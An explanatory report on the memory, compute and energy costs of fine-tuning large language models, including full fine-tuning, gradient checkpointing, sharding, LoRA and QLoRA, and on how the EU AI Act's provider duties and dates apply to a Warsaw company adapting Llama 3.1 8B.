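# The energy and compute costs of fine-tuning large AI models, and what the EU AI Act requires on energy

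## What fine-tuning is, what it costs, and who the AI Act regulates

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained AI model on a smaller set of data to adapt it to a task or style. A company that wants a language model for its own purposes usually starts with a general model that another company has trained at great expense, and pays only for the extra training. This still takes specialised chips, time and electricity.

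Since August 2025, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, including documenting how much energy the models consume. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model may or may not share those duties.

### Parameters, tokens and pretraining

A large language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. As a common rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. Training means running text through the model, measuring how far off its predictions are, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error.

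Developers train large AI models in two main stages, described in Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In pretraining, the model trains at massive scale on a simple task such as predicting the next word. In post-training, the developer tunes the model to follow instructions, match human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding. Much of post-training is itself fine-tuning, which the original developer does before release. Anyone who obtains the parameters afterwards can fine-tune the model further.

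The example used here is a model of 8 billion parameters, pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, which a company then fine-tunes on 100 million tokens. The first two figures come from *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta's page for the smallest of three models it released in July 2024. The pretraining set was large for its time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 1.8 trillion tokens for the previous generation, Llama 2. The model is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but people still use it, and its page showed about 1.57 million downloads a month in mid-2026.

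The 100 million fine-tuning tokens are an assumption. They equal roughly 75 million words, or 750 books of 100,000 words each. The pretraining data is 150,000 times as large.

Suppose the company is in Warsaw and makes recruitment software. Polish is not among the eight languages Meta lists as supported for the model. Meta's licence lets developers fine-tune the model for other languages if they take responsibility for using it safely. So the company collects Polish job advertisements, CVs and correspondence, and trains the model further on them.

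### One training step

Pretraining and fine-tuning repeat the same short cycle. The AI company Hugging Face divides this cycle into three parts in *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, its guide to training language models on many chips.

1. The forward pass. The software runs a batch of text through the model's layers, from first to last. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own parameters and hands the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are the activations. At the end stands a prediction for each next token, and a comparison with the token that really came next gives one number, the loss, which is larger the worse the predictions were.
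2. The backward pass. Working from the last layer to the first, the software computes how the loss would change if each parameter rose very slightly. The answers together form the gradient, which has one entry for every parameter. This calculation uses the activations from the forward pass, so the chip has to keep them or compute them again.
3. The optimiser update. The optimiser, the rule for changing the parameters, moves each of them a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

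In its simplest form the update is

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter falls by 0.002. The widely used optimiser Adam adds a refinement. For every parameter it keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the move. The two averages have to stay in memory from one step to the next.

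The number of steps in a run depends on the batch size. Hugging Face puts typical recent pretraining batches at 4 to 60 million tokens. At 4 million, pretraining on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.75 million steps, while fine-tuning on the Warsaw company's 100 million tokens takes only 25. Fine-tuning usually uses much smaller batches, partly because 25 adjustments are so few. At 32,000 tokens per batch, the same data provides 3,125 steps. The amount of arithmetic hardly changes, because nearly all of it comes from running each token through the model once forward and once backward, whatever the batch size. Going over the same data a second time doubles the arithmetic.

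Full fine-tuning updates every parameter of the model. Some methods use less compute by training only a small set of parameters and leaving the rest fixed.

### Four costs that people run together

"The cost of fine-tuning" can mean memory, computation, electricity or money, and reducing one does not necessarily reduce the others.

Hugging Face calls memory "a hard limitation" because training cannot proceed if a training step does not fit in it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on Nvidia H100s, graphics processing units (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A run that needs 100 gigabytes cannot start on one of these chips, so the company has to spread it over several or change the method. The memory has to hold the parameters, the gradient, the optimiser's running averages and the activations. The first three depend on the size of the model, and the activations depend also on how much text the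 chip processes at once. Memory use does not depend on the total length of the dataset, so fine-tuning on 100 million tokens needs no more memory than on 1 million.

The computation needed for a training run increases with the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens in the dataset. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The time a run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number that the hardware completes per second. This rate is often written as FLOPS, with a capital S, and is easily confused with the total. No chip sustains its advertised peak speed through a whole training run, because it spends part of the time waiting for data or for other chips. The share of the peak that a run achieves is called its utilisation.

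The electricity and money needed for fine-tuning depend on the hardware and how long it runs. A chip's energy use is its average power draw multiplied by its running time, and whoever rents it pays by the hour. Memory affects how many chips are needed. If the model does not fit on one chip and the company has to rent four, it pays for all four but gets less than four times the speed, because the chips must exchange results.

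Developers can also reduce memory use by performing more operations. With activation recomputation, a common technique, the software discards most of the activations during the forward pass and calculates them again when the backward pass needs them. Hugging Face points out that the run is often faster despite the extra operations, because fetching stored numbers from memory is typically slower than recomputing them. A claim that some method makes fine-tuning "90 per cent cheaper" therefore means little until one knows what its author measured.

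### Watts and watt-hours

Energy figures use two kinds of unit that are easy to mix up. The watt measures power, the rate at which a device uses electricity. A kilowatt is 1,000 watts and a megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts. Watt-hours measure use over time and equal the power in watts multiplied by the hours the device runs, as the US Energy Information Administration explains in *Measuring electricity*. In an example from the US Department of Energy's *How to Read Your Electric Meter*, a 100-watt light bulb that burns for 10 hours uses 1,000 watt-hours, or 1 kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill.

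An H100 chip is rated for a maximum of 700 watts, so an hour at full power uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours, as much as a 100-watt bulb uses in seven hours. A megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run that bulb continuously for nearly fourteen months or a 1,000-watt electric heater for about six weeks.

Meta reports that pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model took 1.46 million chip-hours, or about 167 years on a single chip. If every chip drew its rated maximum of 700 watts throughout, pretraining would have used roughly 1,020 megawatt-hours. Meta adds that others will not have to use that energy again because the model is openly released. Fine-tuning starts from the finished parameters, so the company in Warsaw adds only the electricity for its own 100 million tokens.

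### Models, systems and who answers for them

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021 to regulate AI systems according to the risks they pose. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, recounts that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act therefore has one set of rules for systems and another for models.

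The European Commission explains that a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, Llama 3.1 8B is a model, and a website that uses it to rank CVs that recruiters upload is a system.

*Article 3* of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however it reaches the market. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* lists Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini as examples. Some general-purpose models are also classed as having systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities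 if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four risk levels for AI systems. The top level covers banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The third covers chatbots and deepfakes, which are subject to transparency rules. The fourth covers everything else and carries no obligations. When the Commission drafted its proposal, it estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would be in this fourth group.

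The two roles that matter most are provider and deployer. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the running example, Meta is the provider of the model. If the Warsaw company sells its CV-ranking tool under its own brand, it is the provider of a high-risk system. An employer that uses the tool to choose whom to interview is a deployer.

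The company is also a downstream modifier, meaning that it changes a general-purpose model that another provider made. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, only some modifications make the modifier the provider of a new model under the Commission's July 2025 guidance.

All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information for authorities and for the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. This documentation includes the energy figures. Providers of high-risk systems have quite different duties. They must run a risk management system, keep logs, check the quality of their data, and arrange for human oversight.

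### When the rules apply

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. In 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed some of those dates. These are the dates that affect model providers and high-risk systems.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
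| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws |

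Only the two high-risk dates moved, by sixteen and twelve months. In the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators attribute the delays to late technical standards and slowness in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. The European Parliament's briefing, updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by the time of the update.

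The postponement did not apply to general-purpose models. Their providers had duties from August 2025, but nobody could enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, received its powers (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Office can demand information, request access to a model for testing, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these powers, at least for the most advanced models, as a fallback if technical talks with the provider fail.

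Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have more time to comply, generally until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, is in that group. The high-risk duties for the Warsaw company's CV-ranking tool start on 2 December 2027.

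## The memory and computation needed to update every weight

Full fine-tuning needs the same kinds of working data in memory as pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter example model occupies 16 gigabytes (GB) in the usual 16-bit format, so a gaming graphics card with 24 GB can generate text with it. Training it in the usual way takes 128 GB, not counting the memory needed to process the Warsaw company's CVs.

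### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Most training uses mixed precision. The chip runs the forward and backward passes on 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each and are the fastest for it to multiply. The optimiser uses 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each, because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit parameter. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.001 to a parameter of 1 would therefore round back to 1, even if the optimiser repeated the step a thousand times. To avoid this, the optimiser keeps a 32-bit copy of every parameter, applies the updates to that copy, and rounds the result to 16 bits for the next forward pass.

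Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted what this requires with the optimiser Adam, and later papers still use their count.

| What the memory holds | Bytes per parameter | For 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Parameter, 32-bit copy | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's running average of gradients | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's running average of squared gradients | 4 | 32 GB |
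| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

The optimiser accounts for three-quarters of the total. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the example does not fit on one. The count also explains why GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, was hard to train on the 32 GB chips of 2019. Its parameters take only 3 GB, but training needs 24 GB before counting activations. For a model of 70 billion parameters, *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) gives a figure of 1,120 GB, the full capacity of fourteen 80 GB chips.

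Other set-ups give somewhat different totals. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2025) keeps the gradient in 32 bits, which brings the total to 18 bytes per parameter, or 144 GB for Llama 3.1 8B. *MegaTrain* (2026) gives a minimum of 12 bytes per parameter, without the separate 32-bit copy of the parameters. That would be 96 GB for the same model, still too much for one H100.

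### Activations

Activations come on top. The backward pass needs, for every layer and every token, the numbers that the weights multiplied during the forward pass.

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for one layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models:

activation memory in bytes = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

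Here s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b is the number of sequences the chip processes at once, h is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token inside it), and a is the number of attention heads. Attention is the operation that updates each token's representation using information from other tokens. Each head produces a table comparing all the tokens in a sequence with one another, so doubling the sequence length makes each table four times as large.

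Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 32 attention heads and a width of 4,096. Its layers differ slightly from those in the formula, so the results are rough. One sequence of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, needs about 31 GB of memory for activations. Two such sequences at once need 61 GB. A single sequence of 4,096 tokens needs 104 GB, because doubling the length quadruples the size of the attention tables.

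Even a much smaller model can fill a chip this way. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports measurements on Llama 3.2 1B, which has roughly an eighth as many parameters. Training on 64 examples at a time took 82.7 GB of memory when gradients were computed through 900 tokens of each example, and 26.9 GB when they were computed through only 10. The model and optimiser were the same in both runs, so the 56 GB difference came from activations. According to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026), the optimiser's numbers take up a substantial part of the memory at small batch sizes, while activations can take up nearly all of it at large ones.

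The output of the last layer also takes up memory. For each token, the model produces a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 entries. Bekman and colleagues calculate that one copy of these scores for a sequence of 16,000 tokens takes about 8 GB, and the loss calculation needs two copies. The software that runs the chip also reserves a gigabyte or more. Some free memory is unusable because it is split into pieces that are too small. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw training runs fail with over 30 per cent of the memory still free.

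The software can process a large batch one sequence at a time, so the chip needs only enough activation memory for one sequence. The company's batches of about 32,000 tokens each contain 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The software processes each sequence in turn, adding its gradient to a running total and discarding its activations. The optimiser updates the parameters only after the software has added up all 16 gradients.

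### Recomputing activations instead of storing them

Gradient checkpointing is another name for activation recomputation. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed it for deep neural networks in general in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*. Their method divides the layers into segments and stores only the output of each segment. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the software reruns it forward from the last stored output, uses the recovered activations, and discards them. With n layers in k segments, memory must hold k stored outputs and the activations of the n/k layers in the current segment. This total is smallest when k is the square root of n. A 100-layer network would therefore have 10 segments and store results for about 20 layers at a time instead of 100. In their experiments, the memory for a 1,000-layer image-recognition network fell from 48 GB to 7 GB.

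This adds one forward pass to each step. A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so the work per step rises from the equivalent of three forward passes to four, an increase of a third.

A common choice for transformers is to store only each layer's input. In the example, the formula of Korthikanti and colleagues gives about 0.5 GB of stored inputs for one sequence of 2,048 tokens, plus 1 GB for the layer that the chip is recomputing, compared with 31 GB without checkpointing. They also timed the method on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. The forward and backward passes together took 19.6 milliseconds with all activations stored and 27.2 milliseconds, or 39 per cent longer, with full recomputation.

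A selective version adds much less time. It discards only the results of the attention operation, which are large but quick to recompute. In the same test this took 20.9 milliseconds, 7 per cent longer than storing everything. In the example it leaves about 9 GB of activations for a 2,048-token sequence, and this memory now grows in proportion to sequence length. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, saves a similar amount of memory because it never writes the full tables to memory.

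Very long documents still require a lot of memory. Bekman and colleagues calculate that at 125,000 tokens, the stored layer inputs of Llama 8B alone take up 30.5 gibibytes, or about 33 GB, which they moved to the computer's ordinary memory. For CVs and job advertisements, checkpointing makes activations a small part of the total, but it doesn't reduce the 128 GB needed for parameters, gradients and optimiser.

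### Splitting the work across chips

The simplest way to train on several chips is data parallelism. Each chip holds the whole model and processes its own share of the batch, and the chips average their gradients before each update. This saves time but no memory, since every chip still needs the full 128 GB.

The method in *ZeRO*, now usually called sharding, removes the duplicates by having each chip store only a part, or shard, of the data structures in the table above. Developers can shard the optimiser's numbers alone, the gradient as well, or the 16-bit parameters too. In the example, each chip then has to hold the following amounts, not counting activations.

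| What the chips divide among them | 2 chips | 4 chips | 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (data parallelism) | 128 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Optimiser's numbers | 80 GB | 56 GB | 44 GB |
| Optimiser's numbers and gradient | 72 GB | 44 GB | 30 GB |
| Optimiser's numbers, gradient and parameters | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |

Sharding the optimiser's numbers and the gradient requires no more communication than ordinary data parallelism. Sharding the parameters requires more, because no chip then holds a complete layer. In both the forward and backward passes, the chips collect each layer's missing pieces from one another before computing that layer, then discard them. Rajbhandari and colleagues put the extra traffic at 50 per cent. By Mehta's formulas, each of four chips training the example would send about 24 GB per step under data parallelism and 36 GB with everything sharded, if it processes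 its share of the batch in one go.

With two H100s, the company would have to shard everything, leaving 16 GB per chip for activations and overheads. With four, it could keep all the parameters on every chip and still have 36 GB left on each.

Adding chips also brings diminishing returns in speed. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning*, fitted a curve to timings of data-parallel training. On that curve, 8 chips are about 7.5 times as fast as one, but 64 are only about 33 times as fast.

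### Six operations per parameter per token

Most of a transformer's computation is multiplying a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights. For each token, the work per weight has three parts.

1. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the weight by one input number and adds the product to a running sum. That is 2 FLOP.
2. In the backward pass, the chip receives the gradient for the layer's outputs and has to work out the gradient for its inputs, so that the layer before can continue. It multiplies each weight by one number from the output gradient and adds up the products, another 2 FLOP.
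3. The chip also computes the gradient for the weight itself. It multiplies the input number from the forward pass by the output gradient and adds the product to the total for all tokens in the batch, 2 FLOP more.

The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this rule to compare training runs of very different sizes, and *CWM* (2025) sets out the same derivation. For the running example it gives

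6 × 8 billion parameters × 100 million tokens = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP

for one pass over the data. The optimiser's own arithmetic hardly matters, because it happens once per step and not once per token. At a dozen operations per parameter and 3,125 steps, it adds less than a hundredth of one per cent.

Full gradient checkpointing raises the work to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP in all. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, providers of general-purpose models may leave out activations recomputed to save memory when they compare their training compute with the AI Act's thresholds. The Commission accepts any estimation method accurate to within 30 per cent, so a rule of thumb like this one is accurate enough.

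Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary tables out of their parameter count. The table that turns incoming tokens into numbers has about 0.5 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 8B, and looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic. Counting all 8 billion parameters therefore overstates the computation by 6 or 7 per cent.

### Where the rule fails

The rule covers only arithmetic that involves weights. Attention also compares tokens with one another, which takes more computation as the sequence gets longer. *CWM* gives the extra computation as 6 × s × h × the number of layers, in FLOP per token. For the example, this adds about 3 per cent at 2,048 tokens and 54 per cent at 32,768. At around 61,000 tokens, attention takes as much computation as everything else combined. An estimate for fine-tuning on whole contracts or code repositories has to include attention.

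A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The computation per token therefore depends only on the parameters that the token passes through, but memory must hold all the model's parameters. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion for each token needs about 60 billion FLOP per token, the same as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning would still take 1,600 GB of memory, because all 100 billion parameters count.

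Reinforcement learning departs furthest from the rule. In this kind of fine-tuning, which developers use to train models that reason step by step, the model writes its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, divide each round into generation, assessment and training. A standard method, PPO, involves four models:

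- the model in training
- a frozen reference copy, which serves to keep it from drifting too far
- a reward model, which scores the answers
- a critic, which predicts the score from a partial answer and is itself in training.

If all four models are the same size, each token of an answer takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate, 6 to assess (a forward pass through each of the other three models) and 12 to train two of the models. The total is 20, compared with 6 for training one model alone, not counting the prompts. GRPO, a method without a critic, needs about 10 if a simple program checks the answers. DPO uses ready-made pairs of better and worse answers, so it generates nothing during training and needs about 8. Generation also takes up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic, because the model has to produce each answer one token at a time.

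### Why memory is usually the first barrier

The company in Warsaw is doing ordinary fine-tuning on fairly short texts, so the figure of 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP applies. The Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, and Korthikanti and colleagues trained their 22-billion-parameter model at 41.5 per cent of that peak. At that rate, one A100 would finish the company's job in about ten hours, but the job needs more than the 80 GB of memory that an A100 and an H100 each have.

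The mismatch is greater on consumer hardware. Yang and Wen (2026), in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, point out that an RTX 4090, a gaming card, has ample computing power to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model but only 24 GB of memory. Ni (2026), in *Evaluating LoRA, QLoRA, and Full Fine-Tuning on Compact Language Models*, tried full fine-tuning on this card. A 1.6-billion-parameter model used 15.35 GB, and a 3-billion-parameter model ran out of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the smaller model would have needed 25.6 GB. The lower figure is consistent with keeping everything in 16-bit numbers, which takes 8 bytes per parameter, but Ni does not report the optimiser's number format. Even at 8 bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model would need 64 GB.

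Software can get around the limit by keeping only a few layers on the graphics card at a time, as Yang and Wen's system, SlideFormer, does. The 32-bit parameters and Adam's averages stay in the computer's ordinary memory, where the main processor updates one layer while the card works on the next. This loses little time if each batch is large enough to keep the card busy. In a test on a 14-billion-parameter model with 32 sequences per batch, a layer's backward pass took 340 milliseconds on the card, while the transfer and update took 220. On a PC with 256 GB of ordinary memory, the system trained models of up to 24 billion parameters at over 95 per cent of the card's peak performance. For the company's model, the 32-bit parameters and the averages alone would fill 96 GB. That is more ordinary memory than most office computers have, but it is far cheaper than a second data-centre chip.

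With much more data, computation becomes the main constraint. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens would take the A100 about 1,000 hours. Small organisations rarely have that much specialised text. Their more likely problem is that the model does not fit on the hardware they own, so they have to rent several chips, move data to ordinary memory, or train fewer parameters. In *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, Avinash (2025) trained fewer parameters to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a card with 8 GB of memory.

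## How adapters, quantisation and partial training cut the cost

Full fine-tuning of the example model takes 128 GB of memory. Of this, 112 GB holds the gradient and the optimiser state, which the software needs only for the parameters it changes. Methods that change fewer parameters can avoid most of that 112 GB. They save much less arithmetic, because every token still has to run through the whole model and the gradient usually has to pass back through all of it.

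### LoRA: a small correction beside each matrix

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept all the original weights fixed and trained a small correction beside some of the weight matrices. The name is short for low-rank adaptation. If the matrix W turns k input numbers into d output numbers, the adapted layer computes

output = W × input + (α / r) × B × A × input

The matrix A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. A compresses the k inputs into r numbers, and B expands these into a correction for each of the d outputs. The rank r, commonly between 8 and 64, limits how varied the correction can be. At rank 16, for example, the correction depends on only 16 weighted sums of the inputs. The constant α scales the correction.

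Before training, A holds small random numbers and B holds zeros. Their product is zero, so training starts from the original model. If A were also zero, both matrices would have zero gradients and training would not change them.

Hu and colleagues hypothesised that fine-tuning requires only a simple, low-rank change to the weights, even though the weights are complicated. On GPT-3, whose matrices are up to 12,288 numbers wide, they found that a change of rank one or two was enough for their tasks.

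A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together have 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many. Each of the 32 layers in the example model has seven weight matrices, four in the attention operation and three in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | Original weights | Trained numbers at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
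| Attention: query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33.6 million | 262,144 |
| Attention: key and value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 8.4 million | 163,840 |
| Feed-forward: three matrices | 4,096 × 14,336 | 176.2 million | 884,736 |
| Total for the layer | | 218.1 million | 1,310,720 |

Over 32 layers this makes about 42 million trained parameters, or 0.5 per cent of the model.

When training ends, the developer can add the correction to W permanently, and the model then runs as fast as before. Earlier adapters slowed the model down because they inserted extra layers that the chip had to compute one after another. In a test by Hu and colleagues on a small GPT-2 model, these layers increased the time needed to process a single short text by 20 to 30 per cent.

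The developer can also keep A and B as a separate file, which takes about 84 MB in this example, compared with 16 GB for a complete model. If the Warsaw company wanted a separate version for each of 100 clients, it would need about 24 GB of storage for one complete model and 100 of these files, instead of 1,600 GB for 100 complete models.

### What LoRA saves in memory

The fixed weights stay in 16-bit form and take 16 GB. Only the 42 million new parameters need the full 16 bytes each, which adds 0.7 GB. The total is about 17 GB before activations, less than a seventh of what full fine-tuning takes. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, similarly estimated 15 GB instead of 112 GB for a model of 7 billion parameters.

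The memory saving that made LoRA known was proportionally smaller. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. They started from about 7 bytes per parameter, well below the usual 16. They also reported that the file saved for each task shrank 10,000-fold, from 350 GB to 35 MB, when they used rank 4 and trained corrections for only the query and value matrices.

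LoRA does little to reduce the memory that activations use. To compute the gradient for A, the chip must store the layer's input from the forward pass, just as it would to compute the gradient for W. Kim and Lee, in *Forward Knows Efficient Backward Path*, name these stored activations as the main limit on how much memory parameter-efficient methods can save. In measurements by Biderman and colleagues on eight H100s, LoRA cut peak memory by about 40 per cent when batches were small, but by only about 15 per cent when they were large and activations took up most of the space.

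The company therefore still needs checkpointing. With it, a 2,048-token sequence adds about 1.5 GB of activations and 2 GB of output scores. If the software takes another gigabyte, the job needs roughly 21 GB in total and would just fit on a 24 GB gaming card.

An organisation that already has several large chips gains less from LoRA. Biderman and colleagues point out that sharding a 7-billion-parameter model over eight chips cuts the memory needed for full fine-tuning to 14 GB per chip, less than LoRA needs on a single chip. At 70 billion parameters, full fine-tuning would need 140 GB on each of the eight chips and LoRA 19 GB, so of the two, only LoRA could run on 80 GB chips.

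### Why the arithmetic falls only by a third

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines calculates that fine-tuning with LoRA takes about two-thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning, even when it trains only half a per cent of the parameters.

Of the 6 FLOP per weight per token in full fine-tuning, LoRA drops only the two that go into the gradient for the weight itself. The forward pass has to run through the fixed weights because the prediction depends on them. The gradient has to pass back through them because the corrections in earlier layers cannot learn without it. That leaves 4 FLOP per fixed weight, plus the usual 6 for each of the few new ones:

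(4 × 8 billion + 6 × 42 million) × 100 million tokens = 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP

Full fine-tuning takes 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP. A higher rank reduces the saving. At rank 256, the corrections have about 0.7 billion parameters and the total rises to 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, three-quarters of the full amount.

LoRA also saves less compute under two common conditions, checkpointing and long texts. Checkpointing adds a second forward pass to both methods, so LoRA needs 6 FLOP against 8 for full fine-tuning, a saving of a quarter. LoRA saves nothing on attention's comparison of tokens with one another, which involves no weights and takes a larger share of the compute as texts get longer. At 32,768 tokens per sequence, this work adds about 54 per cent to the compute for full fine-tuning, and LoRA reduces the total by only about 22 per cent.

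Measured times vary far more than this count suggests. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens per second on each chip with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, which shortens a run by 25 per cent. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three models of about 3 billion parameters on one H100 and found LoRA 33 to 38 per cent quicker than full fine-tuning (*Towards Green AI in Fine-tuning Large Language Models via Adaptive Backpropagation*). But in Biderman and colleagues' runs, LoRA processed about 15 per cent fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning with the same batch size.

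Huang and colleagues put corrections beside only the query and value matrices, while Biderman and colleagues put them beside every linear layer and used a standard software library without tuning it for speed. These differences probably matter. Each correction adds two multiplications by very narrow matrices, which need few operations but give the chip little to do in parallel. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2026) demonstrated the general problem with image-recognition layers on an RTX 4090. Layers with identical FLOP counts took different times, depending on how easily the chip could divide up the work. The saving of a third is therefore in arithmetic, and a particular run may save more time than that or none.

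### QLoRA: storing the fixed weights in 4 bits

With LoRA, nearly all the remaining 17 GB consists of weights that never change. They don't need the precision that small updates require, so the software can store them in fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) combined quantisation with LoRA.

1. Before training, the software divides each weight matrix into blocks of 64 weights. It divides every weight in a block by the largest absolute value in that block, so that all of them lie between −1 and 1.
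2. It replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 preset values. Four bits are enough to record which one.
3. Whenever a layer has to multiply by its weights, the software looks up the 16-bit values, multiplies them by the block's scale, uses the result and discards it.
4. The gradient passes back through these restored weights to the LoRA matrices, which stay in 16 bits and are the only part that learns.

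The preset values lie closer together near zero, because the weights of a trained model form a bell curve around zero. With only 16 values, the spacing matters a good deal. Dettmers and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Averaged over models of up to 13 billion parameters, it was 27.4 with their spacing and 34.3 with ordinary 4-bit integers.

Storing one 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. Dettmers and colleagues quantised the scales too, a step they call double quantisation, which cuts this to 0.127 bits. At 4.127 bits per weight, the example's 8 billion parameters would take 4.1 GB. Software often leaves the vocabulary tables in 16 bits, which brings the total to about 5.7 GB. For the original LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues report 5 GB.

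With the LoRA matrices, checkpointed activations, output scores and overheads, the company would need roughly 9 to 11 GB of memory, so a 12 GB card could be enough.

At this point the rank has little effect on memory use. In a breakdown for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the LoRA matrices took 26 megabytes, while the gradients for their inputs took 567 megabytes without checkpointing. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that developers can add corrections beside every layer with little extra memory, and doing so turned out to be important for quality.

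Long sequences can still cause brief peaks in memory use. QLoRA handles these with paged optimisers, which move the optimiser's numbers to the computer's ordinary memory when the chip runs out and fetch them back for the next update. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of speed for a 65-billion-parameter model with 16 sequences per batch. They did not measure how much the paging itself slows a run, because paging is rare.

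QLoRA made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single chip with 48 GB of memory. Full fine-tuning in 16 bits would have needed more than 780 GB. The QLoRA paper also reports training a 33-billion-parameter chatbot in under 12 hours on a consumer card with 24 GB.

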